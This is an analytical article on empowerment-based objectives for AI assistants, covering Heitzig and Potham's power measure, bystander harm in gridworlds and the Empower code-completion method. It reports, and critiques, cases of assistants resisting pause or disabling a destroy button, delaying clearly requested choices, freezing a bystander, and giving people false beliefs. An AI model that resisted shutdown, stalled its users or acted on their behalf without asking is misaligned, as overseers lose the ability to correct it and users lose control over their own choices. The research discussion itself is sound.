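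In the discussion, Cannell settled on the narrower position that empowerment stands in for people's long-term wants, while the AI learns their short-term wants separately. But having a child is a long-term want. Cannell treats sex and reproduction as the main exception to his argument, and suggests that people who exist as software won't need to reproduce.

Another objection is that the formula itself counts influence people can't use. An AI could make you sit in front of a box that encrypted everything you did and used the result to decide the fate of the universe. Your actions would have enormous influence, but you couldn't use it to get anything you wanted. *Reaction to "Empowerment is (almost) All We Need"* (2023) concludes that the difficulty is defining power, and proposes maximising the diversity of states in the universe instead. Somebody would still have to decide which states count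 as different, and the box could also produce a wide range of states.

### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Heitzig and Potham define power as the ability to attain goals. Their measure starts from a list of goals the user might have, where a goal is any set of states that the user might want the world to be in. The *goal-attainment capability* C(s, g) is the probability that the user would reach goal g from state s, with a discount for delay:

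C(s, g) = 1 if s already satisfies g, and otherwise γ × the average of C(s′, g)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is slightly less than 1. If the world has reached a final state that doesn't satisfy g, C is 0. The average assumes that the user is pursuing g. The assistant behaves the same way for every g, because it doesn't know the user's goal.

The user's *individual power* combines these capabilities:

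I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over all possible goals. The exponent ζ (zeta), which Heitzig and Potham usually set to 2, is greater than 1 and gives extra weight to goals the user can reach reliably. If we ignore delay, a user who can choose any one of k goals and be certain of getting it scores log₂ k bits, the same as under empowerment. The score is 0 if the same goal comes about whatever the user does, and negative if chance decides which goal comes about.

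The two measures differ when the user doesn't know how to use their influence. The passenger at the harbour wants to reach either the island or the mainland, but doesn't know which pier is which. She has an even chance of reaching whichever one she wants, so her power is log₂(0.5² + 0.5²), or −1 bit. If somebody tells her which pier is which, her power rises to 1 bit. Her empowerment, calculated from the full state, is 1 bit in both cases. The encrypting box also scores low on individual power, because its user can't reliably reach any particular goal.

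### The axioms behind the formula

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms they think any such measure should satisfy. Their six axioms for capability require, for example, that C depends only on the probabilities of what happens and is 0 only for goals the user can't reach. Many formulas satisfy all six, and Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest. The seven axioms for individual power leave much less freedom in choosing a formula.

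| Axiom | What it adds to the formula |
|---|---|
| It doesn't matter which goal has which capability | Every goal gets the same treatment |
| Power changes smoothly and rises with each capability | The function is continuous and increasing |
| A goal with the same capability in two situations doesn't affect which gives more power | Power depends on a sum of f(C) over goals |
| Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing | f(0) = 0, and f is the same for any number of goals |
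| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | f curves upwards |
| Shrinking all capabilities by the same factor doesn't change any ranking | f(C) is proportional to C^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| Power in two unrelated situations adds up | The logarithm |

The last row follows because the probabilities of independent events multiply. If you have a 50% chance of attaining each of two independent goals, you have a 25% chance of attaining both. A logarithm turns such products into sums.

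The first axiom is easy to dispute, because it gives the ability to see a doctor no more weight than the ability to see a particular film. A designer can also change the result by splitting one goal into many. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this and suggest making every possible state a goal instead. That would limit the designer's discretion, but it would bring back the switchboard problem, since every arrangement of the switches would again count as something the user might want.

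The fifth axiom is also a value judgment. Suppose a user has a 50% chance of attaining either of two goals, and the assistant changes this to 60% for one and 40% for the other. With ζ = 2, the sum rises from 0.5 to 0.52. But a user who is equally likely to have either goal still succeeds half the time.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain that a small ζ favours many moderate capabilities and a large ζ favours a few strong ones. Ten goals that the user can attain half the time add up to 5 when ζ is 1 and 2.5 when ζ is 2, while three certain goals add up to 3 in both cases. Heitzig and Potham argue for setting ζ to 2 mainly because it makes the measure symmetric. A person who can choose freely among k outcomes then scores log₂ k, and a person whose outcome is picked from the k by chance scores −log₂ k.

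### How long should a menu be?

An assistant that maximises empowerment would offer as many distinct options as possible. Heitzig and Potham show that their measure favours a shorter menu if users sometimes choose badly. Each option on the menu satisfies a different goal, and the user is noisily rational, so with k options they pick the right one with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where β measures how reliably they choose. Individual power is then log₂ k + ζ log₂ [e^β / (e^β + k − 1)]. The first term rises as the menu gets longer, and the second falls. They balance when

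k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is 6.4, and the best whole number is 6.

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Empowerment (bits) | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 1 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 60% | 2.58 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 28% | 4.32 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 7% | 6.64 | −1.05 |

The best menu has 2 options if β is 1 and 19 if β is 3, so an assistant that slightly misjudges β, which measures how well somebody chooses, will offer a menu several times too long or too short.

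Heitzig and Potham attribute the short menu to the user's limited rationality, but its length depends just as much on ζ. Suppose a diner is equally likely to want any of 100 dishes, and the assistant doesn't know which. A menu of six includes the right dish 6% of the time, and the diner then picks it 60% of the time, so they get what they want 3.6% of the time. With all 100 dishes on the menu, that rises to 6.9%. The longer menu always gives the diner a better chance, however many mistakes they make. The measure scores the six-dish menu higher because ζ makes reliable access to a few dishes count for more than unreliable access to many.

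People may find a long menu tiring or slow to read, which the model leaves out. It also leaves out the most obvious way to shorten a menu, dropping the dishes this diner probably won't want. An assistant can't do that without some idea of the diner's goals.

### Asking before acting

The repaired measure also gives an assistant a reason to check whether an order is a mistake. In Heitzig and Potham's example, the user wants the assistant to do either A or B, but gives the wrong order 10% of the time. Before acting, the assistant can ask the user to repeat the order one or more times, starting again if the orders don't match. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the user's capability for whichever goal they have is 0.891 if the assistant obeys the first order, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation, and 0.958 if it asks for two. One confirmation is best because it catches most mistakes, and the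 delay from a second reduces capability more than the fewer errors increase it. If the user made mistakes only 1% of the time, the assistant would do better to obey at once.

They also show that the assistant would make binding promises about how it will react, for instance by labelling its buttons and sticking to the labels. People can plan better when they know what a button does. Standard empowerment gives an assistant no reason for either behaviour, because it ignores the user's mistakes and beliefs.

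The example assumes that the assistant gives no weight to the user's power at later times, which matters a great deal when a choice is permanent. In the full objective, with one user and the simplest settings, each step carries a penalty of 2^−I, and the assistant tries to minimise the discounted total. The penalty is 1 for a step at 0 bits and one half for a step at 1 bit.

Suppose A and B are the only possible goals, the user never makes mistakes, and the choice can't be undone. Once the user has A, they can't get B, so their power is 0 bits from then on. If both discounts are 0.99, obeying at once gives a total penalty of 99.5. If the assistant instead has a 1 in 20 chance of obeying each order, the total falls to 95.3, about the lowest possible with any fixed probability. The user would wait 20 steps on average for something they had asked for clearly every time. The penalty for refusing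 forever would be far higher, because the user couldn't attain either goal. So the repair stops the assistant from blocking a commitment outright but still rewards it for delaying one.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the assistant forms beliefs about the user's actual goals and weights the sum accordingly. In this example, it would obey at once if it were more than about 98% sure that the user wanted A. It would also accept a couple's decision to have a child once it was confident that they meant it, but it would be relying on its inference of their goals.

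### Pausing the assistant

Heitzig and Potham conclude that their assistant would probably let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it. A pause button gives the user an extra choice, which is worth 1 bit of power, but the user loses the assistant's help while it is paused. Destroying the assistant makes that loss permanent. In one simulation, the user had 100 bits of power with the assistant's help and 90 without it. The assistant disabled the destroy button unless the chance that the user would press it was negligible. It enabled the pause button only if the chance that the user would press it at any step was below about one in 11.

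That calculation doesn't match their own objective. It treats the cost of a step at y bits as falling in proportion to a power of y, such as 1/y, when the objective makes it 2^−y. Under the objective as they define it, again with the simplest settings, the assistant allows a pause only if the probability of one is below

1 / (γ(2^d − 1))

where d is the number of bits that the assistant's help adds. With d = 10, as in the simulation, the limit is about one in 1,000. With d = 3 it is about one in 7, and with d = 1 there is no limit. The more useful the assistant is, the less willing it is to be paused. The destroy button fares worse. Even if its help added only 1 bit and nobody ever paused it, the assistant would enable that button only if the chance of its use at each step were below about one in 600.

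The assistant uses its own estimate of d, so an assistant that overestimated how much it was helping would be especially hard to stop. Cannell argues that an AI with the correct objective has no need to accept correction, but people want to be able to switch a machine off because its objective, or its estimate, may be wrong. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the assistant assume that at each step it has a small chance of breaking down or starting to reduce people's power, which would give it a reason not to make people dependent on it.

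### What the assistant needs to know

To calculate individual power, an assistant needs a list of possible goals, a model of what follows from each action, and a model of how people would behave if they had each goal. The model of behavior has to include people's habits and mistakes, and what they expect others to do. Standard empowerment doesn't need a model of behavior, but goal inference uses a very similar one and is open to the same errors.

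Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce models that are convenient but wrong. An assistant that overestimated how reliably people choose would also overestimate how much power it had given them. It might also give people false beliefs about each other when that raised its score. To limit the damage from such flaws, the assistant is more likely to choose higher-scoring actions but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham also call for independent researchers to look for ways the whole approach could fail.

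*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) reports a single, small experiment. A simulated person wants to reach a square on the far side of a locked door. A robot can fetch the key and open the door, but it doesn't know where the person wants to go. Every open square counts as a possible goal.

The robot first learned how the person would act for each goal if they assumed the robot might do the worst thing it hadn't ruled out. It then learned its own policy, with ζ = 2. In all five training runs, it picked up the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. If it had stayed in the doorway, it would have blocked the person just as the locked door had.

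This shows that a robot can learn from the measure, but not that the measure is better than empowerment, because the experiment had no comparison method and Franzmeyer and colleagues' helpers had already learned to open doors and keep out of the way by increasing another agent's choices. The results on menus, confirmation and buttons come from calculations, not from trained assistants.

### When help for one person harms another

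So far the assistant has had only one person to consider. Yang and colleagues study how an assistant affects a *bystander*, a person it doesn't serve. Their example is a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else to arrange their work.

They define *bystander disempowerment* as

D = J(reference) − J(trained)

where J is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over an episode with a discount for later steps. "Trained" is the assistant that has learned to help the user, and "reference" is another assistant in the same environment. In the experiments, the reference acts at random. If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

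They also prove a condition under which this must happen. Some actions help the user but harm the bystander. Suppose a trained assistant takes five more of these actions per episode than the reference does, and the bystander loses at least 0.2 bits from each. The bystander then loses at least 1 bit in total, and is worse off if they gain less than 1 bit from everything else the assistant does. The condition is of limited use for predicting harm, because you have to know the losses and gains before you can apply it.

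Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts on a five-by-five grid. The user and the bystander each headed for a goal, which moved to a new square whenever they reached it. Boxes blocked their way. The researchers trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach their goal. They call the second method goal inference, though they write in their description of the environment that this assistant could observe the goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander, with 100 layouts in each row.

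| What the assistant can do | Empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two objectives is statistically significant only in the last two rows. The definition counts any fall in the bystander's empowerment, so an assistant that was equally likely to help or hinder them would score about 50%. Most of the figures are not far from that, except the 96% for goal inference, which is much worse, and the 31% and 27% for empowerment, which are better.

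The choice of reference also affects the results. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant left the box there because the user never needed to go that way. The reference was a random assistant, which sometimes moves the box by accident, so leaving the box in place counted as disempowerment. It would not have counted if the reference had been an assistant that did nothing.

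In other layouts, the harm was more direct. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. This happened with empowerment but not with goal inference. Another assistant arranged the boxes to leave only a narrow gap, then stood in it until the user approached.

### The frozen bystander

When the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time (last row of the table), goal inference disempowered the bystander in nearly every layout, while empowerment had the lowest disempowerment rate of all. In the layout that Yang and colleagues examined closely, the goal-inference assistant froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user.

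Their explanation is that a moving bystander can get in the user's way, so an assistant that pursues only the user's goal gains by keeping the bystander still. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do this because it estimated the user's empowerment from three-step simulations in which the bystander moved at random, which already allowed for the bystander's movements.

If that explanation is right, the bystander was protected by a shortcut in the estimate, not by the objective. Suppose the user can go through either of two doors, and 20% of the time a bystander blocks the chosen door and the user stays in place. The user's empowerment is then 0.8 bits. Freezing the bystander out of the way would raise it to 1 bit, so an assistant that calculated empowerment exactly, using what the bystander would really do, would have a reason to freeze the bystander. The low rate of 27% may therefore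 not hold for better estimates.

### Dividing power between people

One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 layouts in which people had to pick up a key before they could enter a goal. An assistant trained only on the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In those 106 layouts, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also collected more reward, but the user collected significantly less. The method requires information about which actions each bystander can take, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give each person's empowerment.

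A sum can also justify taking everything from one person if another gains enough. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that prevents some of these trades:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over everyone affected, I is each person's individual power, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the measure favours those with the least power. They also derive this formula from axioms. One requires that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, without reversing their ranking, always improves the total. Another requires that adding an all-powerful person to the group leaves the total unchanged. The table compares the formula with a simple sum when ξ = 1.

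| Assistant's choice | User (bits) | Bystander (bits) | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Favour the user | 10 | 0 | 10 | −0.001 |
| Help both | 4 | 4 | 8 | 3 |

An assistant that maximised the sum would favour the user and leave the bystander with no choice. One that maximised P would help both, and would do nothing rather than favour the user.

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham recommend ξ = 1 because it protects a person's last choice between two options. If everyone starts with 1 bit, no gain for one other person can make up for reducing somebody to 0. But if two others each go from 1 bit to 10 while the third drops to 0, P rises from −0.58 to almost 0, so the assistant would take away the third person's last choice. The 2026 paper gives the general rule that the protection holds against gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 other people. Protecting against gains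 by a million others would require a ξ of about 20.

This objective gives the user no priority over other people. A personal assistant might spend its time helping a neighbour who has fewer options than the person who bought it. Users were worse off in Yang and colleagues' joint experiment, which suggests that the buyer would notice. Heitzig and Potham's gridworld contained only one person, so it didn't test how the objective divides power between people.

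They also propose using the measure as a limit instead of a goal. The assistant could infer and pursue what its user wants, but only through actions it doesn't expect to reduce people's combined power in the long run. It could then favour its user without freezing anyone who got in the way, though it would still need a model of how each bystander behaves.

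## How was a language model trained to empower programmers?

Until 2025, the assistants that researchers trained on empowerment moved boxes, opened doors or flew simulated spacecraft. Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types, and were, to their knowledge, the first to train a language model this way. They wanted to spare programmers the common annoyance of accepting a large block of suggested code and then having to repair the one part that rests on a wrong guess about what they wanted.

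Ellis and colleagues developed a method called Empower, which teaches the assistant to write the obvious part of the code and stop before the next decision. The assistant could instead ask programmers what they want, but frequent questions interrupt their work.

### Where to stop

The state is the program text so far, and the assistant's action is a piece of text to add to it. The user accepts or rejects the suggestion and then types some text of their own, or declares the program finished. The text is divided into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or symbols.

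The assistant trains on finished programs, and Ellis and colleagues assume that a programmer would have accepted the text they went on to write. That leaves only the question of how much of it the assistant should learn to suggest, which Empower answers as follows:

1. Cut a finished program at a random point.
2. Use a language model to calculate the probability of each token that follows in the real program, given the text before it.
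3. Multiply these probabilities together, and keep the longest stretch whose product stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to produce that stretch after the cut, and then stop.

Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the cut comes after "for i" in the line "for i in range(n)".

| Next token | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| in | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| range | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| ( | 0.95 | 0.90 |
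| n | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The fourth token takes the product below 0.80, so the assistant learns to suggest "in range(" and let the user decide how many times the loop should run. After training, it doesn't need to calculate the product, because it has learned when to stop from thousands of such examples.

The probabilities come from the assistant model before training. The model is given the code so far but not the problem the program is meant to solve. If it were also given the problem, it might assign high probability to most of the program and leave the user little to write.

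Since the rule multiplies probabilities, it also limits the length of a suggestion. If every token has a probability of 99%, the product falls below 0.80 at the 23rd token, and the suggestion ends there even though the user has nothing to decide. A suggestion can also include a real decision if it comes early and one answer is common enough. The rule doesn't need a list of goals, but it still involves guessing what the user wants. Ellis and colleagues instructed the assistant to try to infer what code the user wants next.

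### The link to empowerment

The derivation starts from effective empowerment, the influence that a user's actual behaviour has on later states. Ellis and colleagues set the discount γ to 0, so only the immediate effect of the user's next token counts. If ℓ is the text so far, a is the next token the user types and ℓ⁺ is the later text, then

I(a; ℓ⁺ | ℓ) = H(a | ℓ) − H(a | ℓ⁺, ℓ) ≤ H(a | ℓ)

The second entropy can't be negative, so the user's influence is at most the uncertainty about their next token. Ellis and colleagues estimate that uncertainty from a single sample, the token the programmer really wrote:

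H(a | ℓ) ≈ −log₂ q(a | ℓ)

where q is the probability from the language model. The right-hand side is the token's *surprise*, which is 0.03 bits for a token with a probability of 98% and 0.74 bits for one with 60%. Adding up the surprise of successive tokens is the same as multiplying their probabilities, and a threshold of 0.80 corresponds to a total of 0.32 bits. Text with little surprise would give the user little influence if they typed it, so the assistant may as well type it for them.

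This argument is about the text the assistant takes over, and it doesn't show that the assistant increases the user's influence over the finished program. Suppose a program has 100 tokens, of which 80 are predictable and carry 2 bits of surprise in total, while the other 20 carry 18 bits. A user who types the whole program contributes 20 bits, or 0.2 bits per token. If the assistant writes the 80 predictable tokens and the user accepts them without checking, the user types only 20 tokens and contributes 0.9 bits with each, but their influence over the whole program drops from 20 bits to 18.

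The single sample also makes the stopping point depend on which option the programmer chose. Suppose that at some point 90% of programmers write "<" and 10% write "<=". If the cut comes just before that symbol, a program with "<" yields an example in which the assistant writes "<", since 0.90 is above the threshold, while a program with "<=" yields one in which the assistant suggests nothing. So the assistant mostly learns to write "<", though the choice may determine whether a loop includes its last item.

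### Predictable does not mean unimportant

Little of the original idea is left, though this is hard to see from the inequality. The later text includes the token the user has just typed, so anyone who sees the later text knows what that token was. The second entropy is therefore zero, and the user's influence equals the uncertainty about their next token. Franzmeyer and colleagues called this quantity immediate choice, and it depends only on how predictable the user is.

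In the earlier examples with doors, an action counted only if it changed where the person ended up. Here every token counts, because every token becomes part of the text. If a programmer is equally likely to call a variable "i", "j", "k" or "index", the choice is worth 2 bits, even though the program does the same thing whichever name is used. The choice between "<" and "<=" is worth only 0.47 bits, even though it can determine whether the program works.

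One remedy would be to measure the programmer's influence over the program's behavior instead of its text. The variable's name would then count for zero bits, while the comparison could still count for 0.47. But a predictable choice would count for little, however important it was. If 98% of programmers store a customer's records permanently and 2% delete them after a month, that choice counts for at most 0.14 bits.

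Empowerment in the strict sense avoids this second problem because it doesn't depend on habits, but it would count a choice between two button colours as 1 bit, the same as the choice about customers' records.

The problem becomes more serious outside code completion. Ellis and colleagues suggest that an assistant navigating an application could detect when the user would predictably take an action, and take it automatically. Most people who reach the last page of an online order press "buy", so such an assistant could press it for them and spend their money without asking.

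With the same threshold, better models would also leave users fewer decisions, because they can predict more of a programmer's choices, including those the programmer would have liked to reconsider. A weak model stops even where the user has nothing to decide. For example, if it can't predict the name of a library function, it stops there and the user has to look the name up.

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) says an assistant should involve the user when there are alternative paths, trade-offs or commitments, but concludes that there is no principled way yet to identify these moments. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) presents Aporia, a programming assistant that asks the user explicit questions about design decisions. In the paper's example, a programmer is adding access control to a website for reviewing papers, and Aporia asks whether reviewing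 should be double-blind. It stores the answer in a list that the programmer can edit, and writes tests to check that the code matches the answer. If an assistant trained with Empower found the double-blind version probable enough, it would write that version without asking.

### Simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower with language models simulating the user. The assistants were small models with 8 or 14 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B). The main simulated user was Gemma-3-27B, a larger model that could see the problem. It worked on 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming exercises. In each round, the assistant made a suggestion, and the user accepted or rejected it and then wrote up to 10 tokens. Each problem lasted at most 50 rounds.

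For training, they had Gemma, which also played the user, write one solution to each of 4,138 exercises from the website Codeforces. They did not check whether the solutions were correct. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B in both roles. Neither experiment tested an assistant with a simulated user whose writing it had not trained on.

They compared Empower with two kinds of baseline. The first kind was untrained and could write either any amount ("Base") or at most 10 tokens ("Base-10"). The second kind was trained on the same programs as Empower, but learned to always suggest the next 10 or 20 tokens ("SFT-10" and "SFT-20", for supervised fine-tuning). The table gives the percentage of problems for which the finished program passed every test.

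| Simulated user | Assistant | Empower | SFT-10 | SFT-20 | Base-10 | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 10.1 | 8.6 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 10.1 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 10.4 | 9.7 | 15.6 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 15.2 | 16.7 | 19.8 | 18.3 |
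| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9 | 16.5 | 14.5 | 17.4 | 16.1 |

Empower had the highest success rate in every row. The 2025 version of the paper summarises these results as an average gain of 192% over an SFT baseline, but the detailed results don't support that figure. With Gemma as the user, the average gain is 117% over SFT-20 and 109% over SFT-10. The closest figure is a 191% gain over SFT-20, from a single comparison in which Llama-3.1-8B helped Llama-3.3-70B. In the abstract of the version at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ellis and colleagues give the same results for the study with real people but leave out the 192% figure and the simulation.

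SFT is also a weak baseline. With Llama-3.3-70B as the user, assistants trained with SFT nearly always did worse than the same models without training. This is probably because SFT teaches an assistant to write the next 20 tokens whether or not it could know them, so an assistant that can't see the problem learns to guess confidently. Empower's gain over the best baseline in each row ranges from 10% to 151%. The 10% gain is a difference of 2 percentage points, about the size of the standard error on each figure.

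Ellis and colleagues also wanted a score that takes account of the user's effort, because a high acceptance rate may only mean that an assistant makes short or plausible suggestions. They define the *discounted pass rate* as the average over all problems of

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

for each correct program, and 0 for each incorrect one. The exponent counts the tokens that the user had to read and write, and writing a token costs five times as much as reading one. A user who reads 500 tokens of suggestions and writes 200 on the way to a correct program scores 0.86. One who writes 400 tokens without any suggestions scores 0.82, so the discount is mild. With Gemma as the user, it lowered the average scores by only 10% to 19%, and Empower again came out ahead throughout. With Llama-3.3-70B as the user, Base-10 had a higher acceptance rate than Empower for all three assistants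 but a lower discounted pass rate.

Several features of the simulation favoured cautious assistants. The simulated user couldn't change earlier code, so accepting one bad suggestion could ruin the program. An overconfident suggestion does less harm to a programmer who can delete it. The simulated user was also instructed not to reject suggestions for being short. It could write at most 500 tokens in total, so a longer program required an assistant whose suggestions it accepted. No trial had the simulated user work alone, so the results show which assistant was best, but not how much any of them helped.

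### Eighteen real programmers

The study with people avoids some of these problems, because participants could edit whatever they liked and had not written the programs used for training. Each of the 18 participants worked on one of two Python exercises, simulating either a player walking on a grid with squares of lava or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They worked for 25 minutes without help, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Neither they nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

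Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained with Empower, and the other, Base-20, was the model without that training, with suggestions limited to 20 tokens. Ellis and colleagues chose these two because people in a pilot study tended to prefer them.

| | Empower | Base-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
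| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants, or 78%, said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. If everyone had chosen by coin toss, at least 14 would have picked Empower 1.5% of the time, and at least 14 would have picked the same assistant, whichever it was, 3.1% of the time. With so few participants, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 94%. Eleven participants found Empower's suggestions more relevant and seven preferred Base-20's on that measure, a split chance could easily produce.

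The acceptance rate was 31% higher with Empower, with a reported p-value of 0.0002. You get about that value if you treat all of the approximately 9,700 suggestions as independent, which overstates the evidence because each person saw hundreds of them. Both rates are also very low. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual rate for JetBrains' programming tools at about 30%, and cites 27.5% for GitHub Copilot in 2022.

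Despite Empower's higher acceptance rate, participants accepted fewer suggestions from it (about 17 each) than from Base-20 (about 21), because Base-20 made so many more. It's also unclear whether the text they accepted from Empower was more accurate. If accepted suggestions were of average length, participants later deleted 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% of the text they accepted from Base-20. These percentages are rough, because people probably accepted shorter suggestions more readily. But participants may have deleted fewer characters with Empower simply because its suggestions were shorter.

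Participants had worked on the exercise for up to 25 minutes before using either assistant, and had a good idea of what they wanted to write. This favors an assistant that finishes lines over one that proposes an approach. The reported results cover participants' preferences and edits, but not whether either assistant helped them finish sooner or pass more tests.

Participants also used an assistant trained with a limit of 4 bits of surprise, instead of the 0.32 used in the simulation, which lowers the probability threshold from 0.80 to about 0.06. In the example of the loop, this assistant would learn to write the fourth token too. It could also learn to continue through three successive choices with even odds, since the probability of guessing all three is 0.125. Ellis and colleagues explain the method to a general audience as training on "text that it is confident every human would write",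 which fits the simulated version far better than the one people tried.

### Empowerment, or stopping when unsure?

You can derive much the same rule without empowerment. If a user accepts a suggestion only when it is exactly what they were about to write, the product of its token probabilities is the chance that they accept it. An assistant that applies a threshold to that product therefore suggests the longest text that is likely enough to be right.

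Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company behind the code editor Cursor trained its completion model on what users accept. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

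so the model should show it only when p is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Empower made 38% fewer than Base-20, with a rate 31% higher.

Hiding weak suggestions has a similar effect. De Moor and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict which suggestions users would accept, and filtered out the rest. In tests with several hundred users, acceptance rates rose by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language. The share of code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%, though the decreases were not statistically significant.

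The cost of correcting mistakes is enough to justify stopping. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Guessing to Placeholding*, examined 3 million interactions with a code completion tool. In 61% of cases, users either edited a suggestion after accepting it, or rejected it and then wrote something at least 80% similar. The researchers therefore trained models to leave a marked gap wherever they are unsure, and carry on with the code after it. If filling a gap costs the user C_gap and correcting a wrong guess costs C_error, the model should leave a gap when the probability of its best guess is below

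1 − C_gap / C_error

If correcting an error takes four times as much effort as filling a gap, the model should guess only when it is at least 75% sure. Models trained with a reward based on the effort of each reduced the expected effort of editing by 19% to 50%.

This derivation explains where to set the threshold, which the derivation from empowerment leaves open. The definition of effective empowerment gives no reason to prefer 0.80 to 0.06, and Ellis and colleagues chose both values by hand. Zhu and colleagues also distinguish two reasons for a model to be unsure. It may lack knowledge that a better model would have, or the text so far may leave several possibilities open. Saving effort is a reason to stop in both cases, but only the second leaves the user with a choice. Neither method measures the two separately.

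The experiments can't show that the theory of empowerment adds anything to this simpler account. The most useful missing baseline is an untrained assistant that stops when the product of its own token probabilities falls below the threshold. *Chat-Ghosting* (2025) tests a similar rule for completing what people type to a chatbot, which ends each suggestion when the model's uncertainty about the next token gets too high. If an assistant with such a rule did as well as Empower, the benefit would come from stopping in the right place rather than from the way Empower was trained.

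Empower has a practical advantage over Cursor's method because it needs only finished text. Cursor's method learns from people's reactions to live suggestions and needs new reactions every couple of hours. Training on finished text also protects Empower from an obvious way to exploit the measure. An assistant rewarded directly for the unpredictability of the user's next token could increase its reward by writing confusing code, after which almost anything might follow. Empower can't learn to do this from its reward, because it only imitates existing programs. That protection would disappear if developers used the same measure as a reward in reinforcement learning.

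To test empowerment itself, researchers would need tasks in which the predictable choices differ from the unimportant ones. They could compare an assistant that stops where the next token is uncertain with one that stops where the user's choice changes what the program does. Competitive programming is a poor setting for this because each problem specifies what the program must do, which leaves the programmer few choices about it. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the method only on such problems, and that real-world code often differs in style and difficulty.

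## Can a user's empowerment be measured in a conversation?

Ellis and colleagues could find everything they needed in the program text, because the text was what the programmer wanted to produce. People who ask a chat model about a job offer or a rash usually want something to change outside the chat, where the model can't observe it. To reward an assistant for increasing a user's influence, developers first need a way to measure that influence from what the user types and what happens to them afterwards.

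### An estimator for text

The closest existing tool is EELMA, which Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner present in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. It estimates the effective empowerment of a language model acting as an agent, for instance by clicking through a website.

1. Record many runs, each a series of observations and actions in text.
2. Use a pretrained language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
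3. Train two contrastive scores like those of Myers and colleagues, one that uses the agent's action and one that ignores it.
4. Average the difference between the two scores over all the runs.

The embeddings are there because people can describe the same state in many ways. A method that counts how often each state occurs would treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as two different states.

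Song and colleagues checked EELMA on text versions of a grid with boxes and of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. Both are small enough that they could calculate empowerment directly. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the direct values was 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means both rank the states in the same order.

Their test with paraphrases is especially relevant because nearly everything in a conversation is a rewording of something. They had a small language model describe each state in varied English. On the grid, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for counting. In the Tower of Hanoi, the true average was 0.295 bits and EELMA's estimate was 0.025. The paper also gives a typical error of 0.127 bits for this test, which is too small to fit those averages unless the two calculations weight the states differently. Some of the paraphrases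 were garbled; for example, one described a stack of four disks as "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first".

The estimates can also be off by an unknown amount. EELMA's networks train in only one direction, unlike Myers and colleagues' networks, so each situation's scores can contain an arbitrary offset. Song and colleagues say that this offset vanishes with large enough batches, but it doesn't affect the networks' answers at any batch size, so larger batches shouldn't remove it. Some of their estimates are negative, which mutual information can't be. The high correlations suggest that the offsets did little harm in small games.

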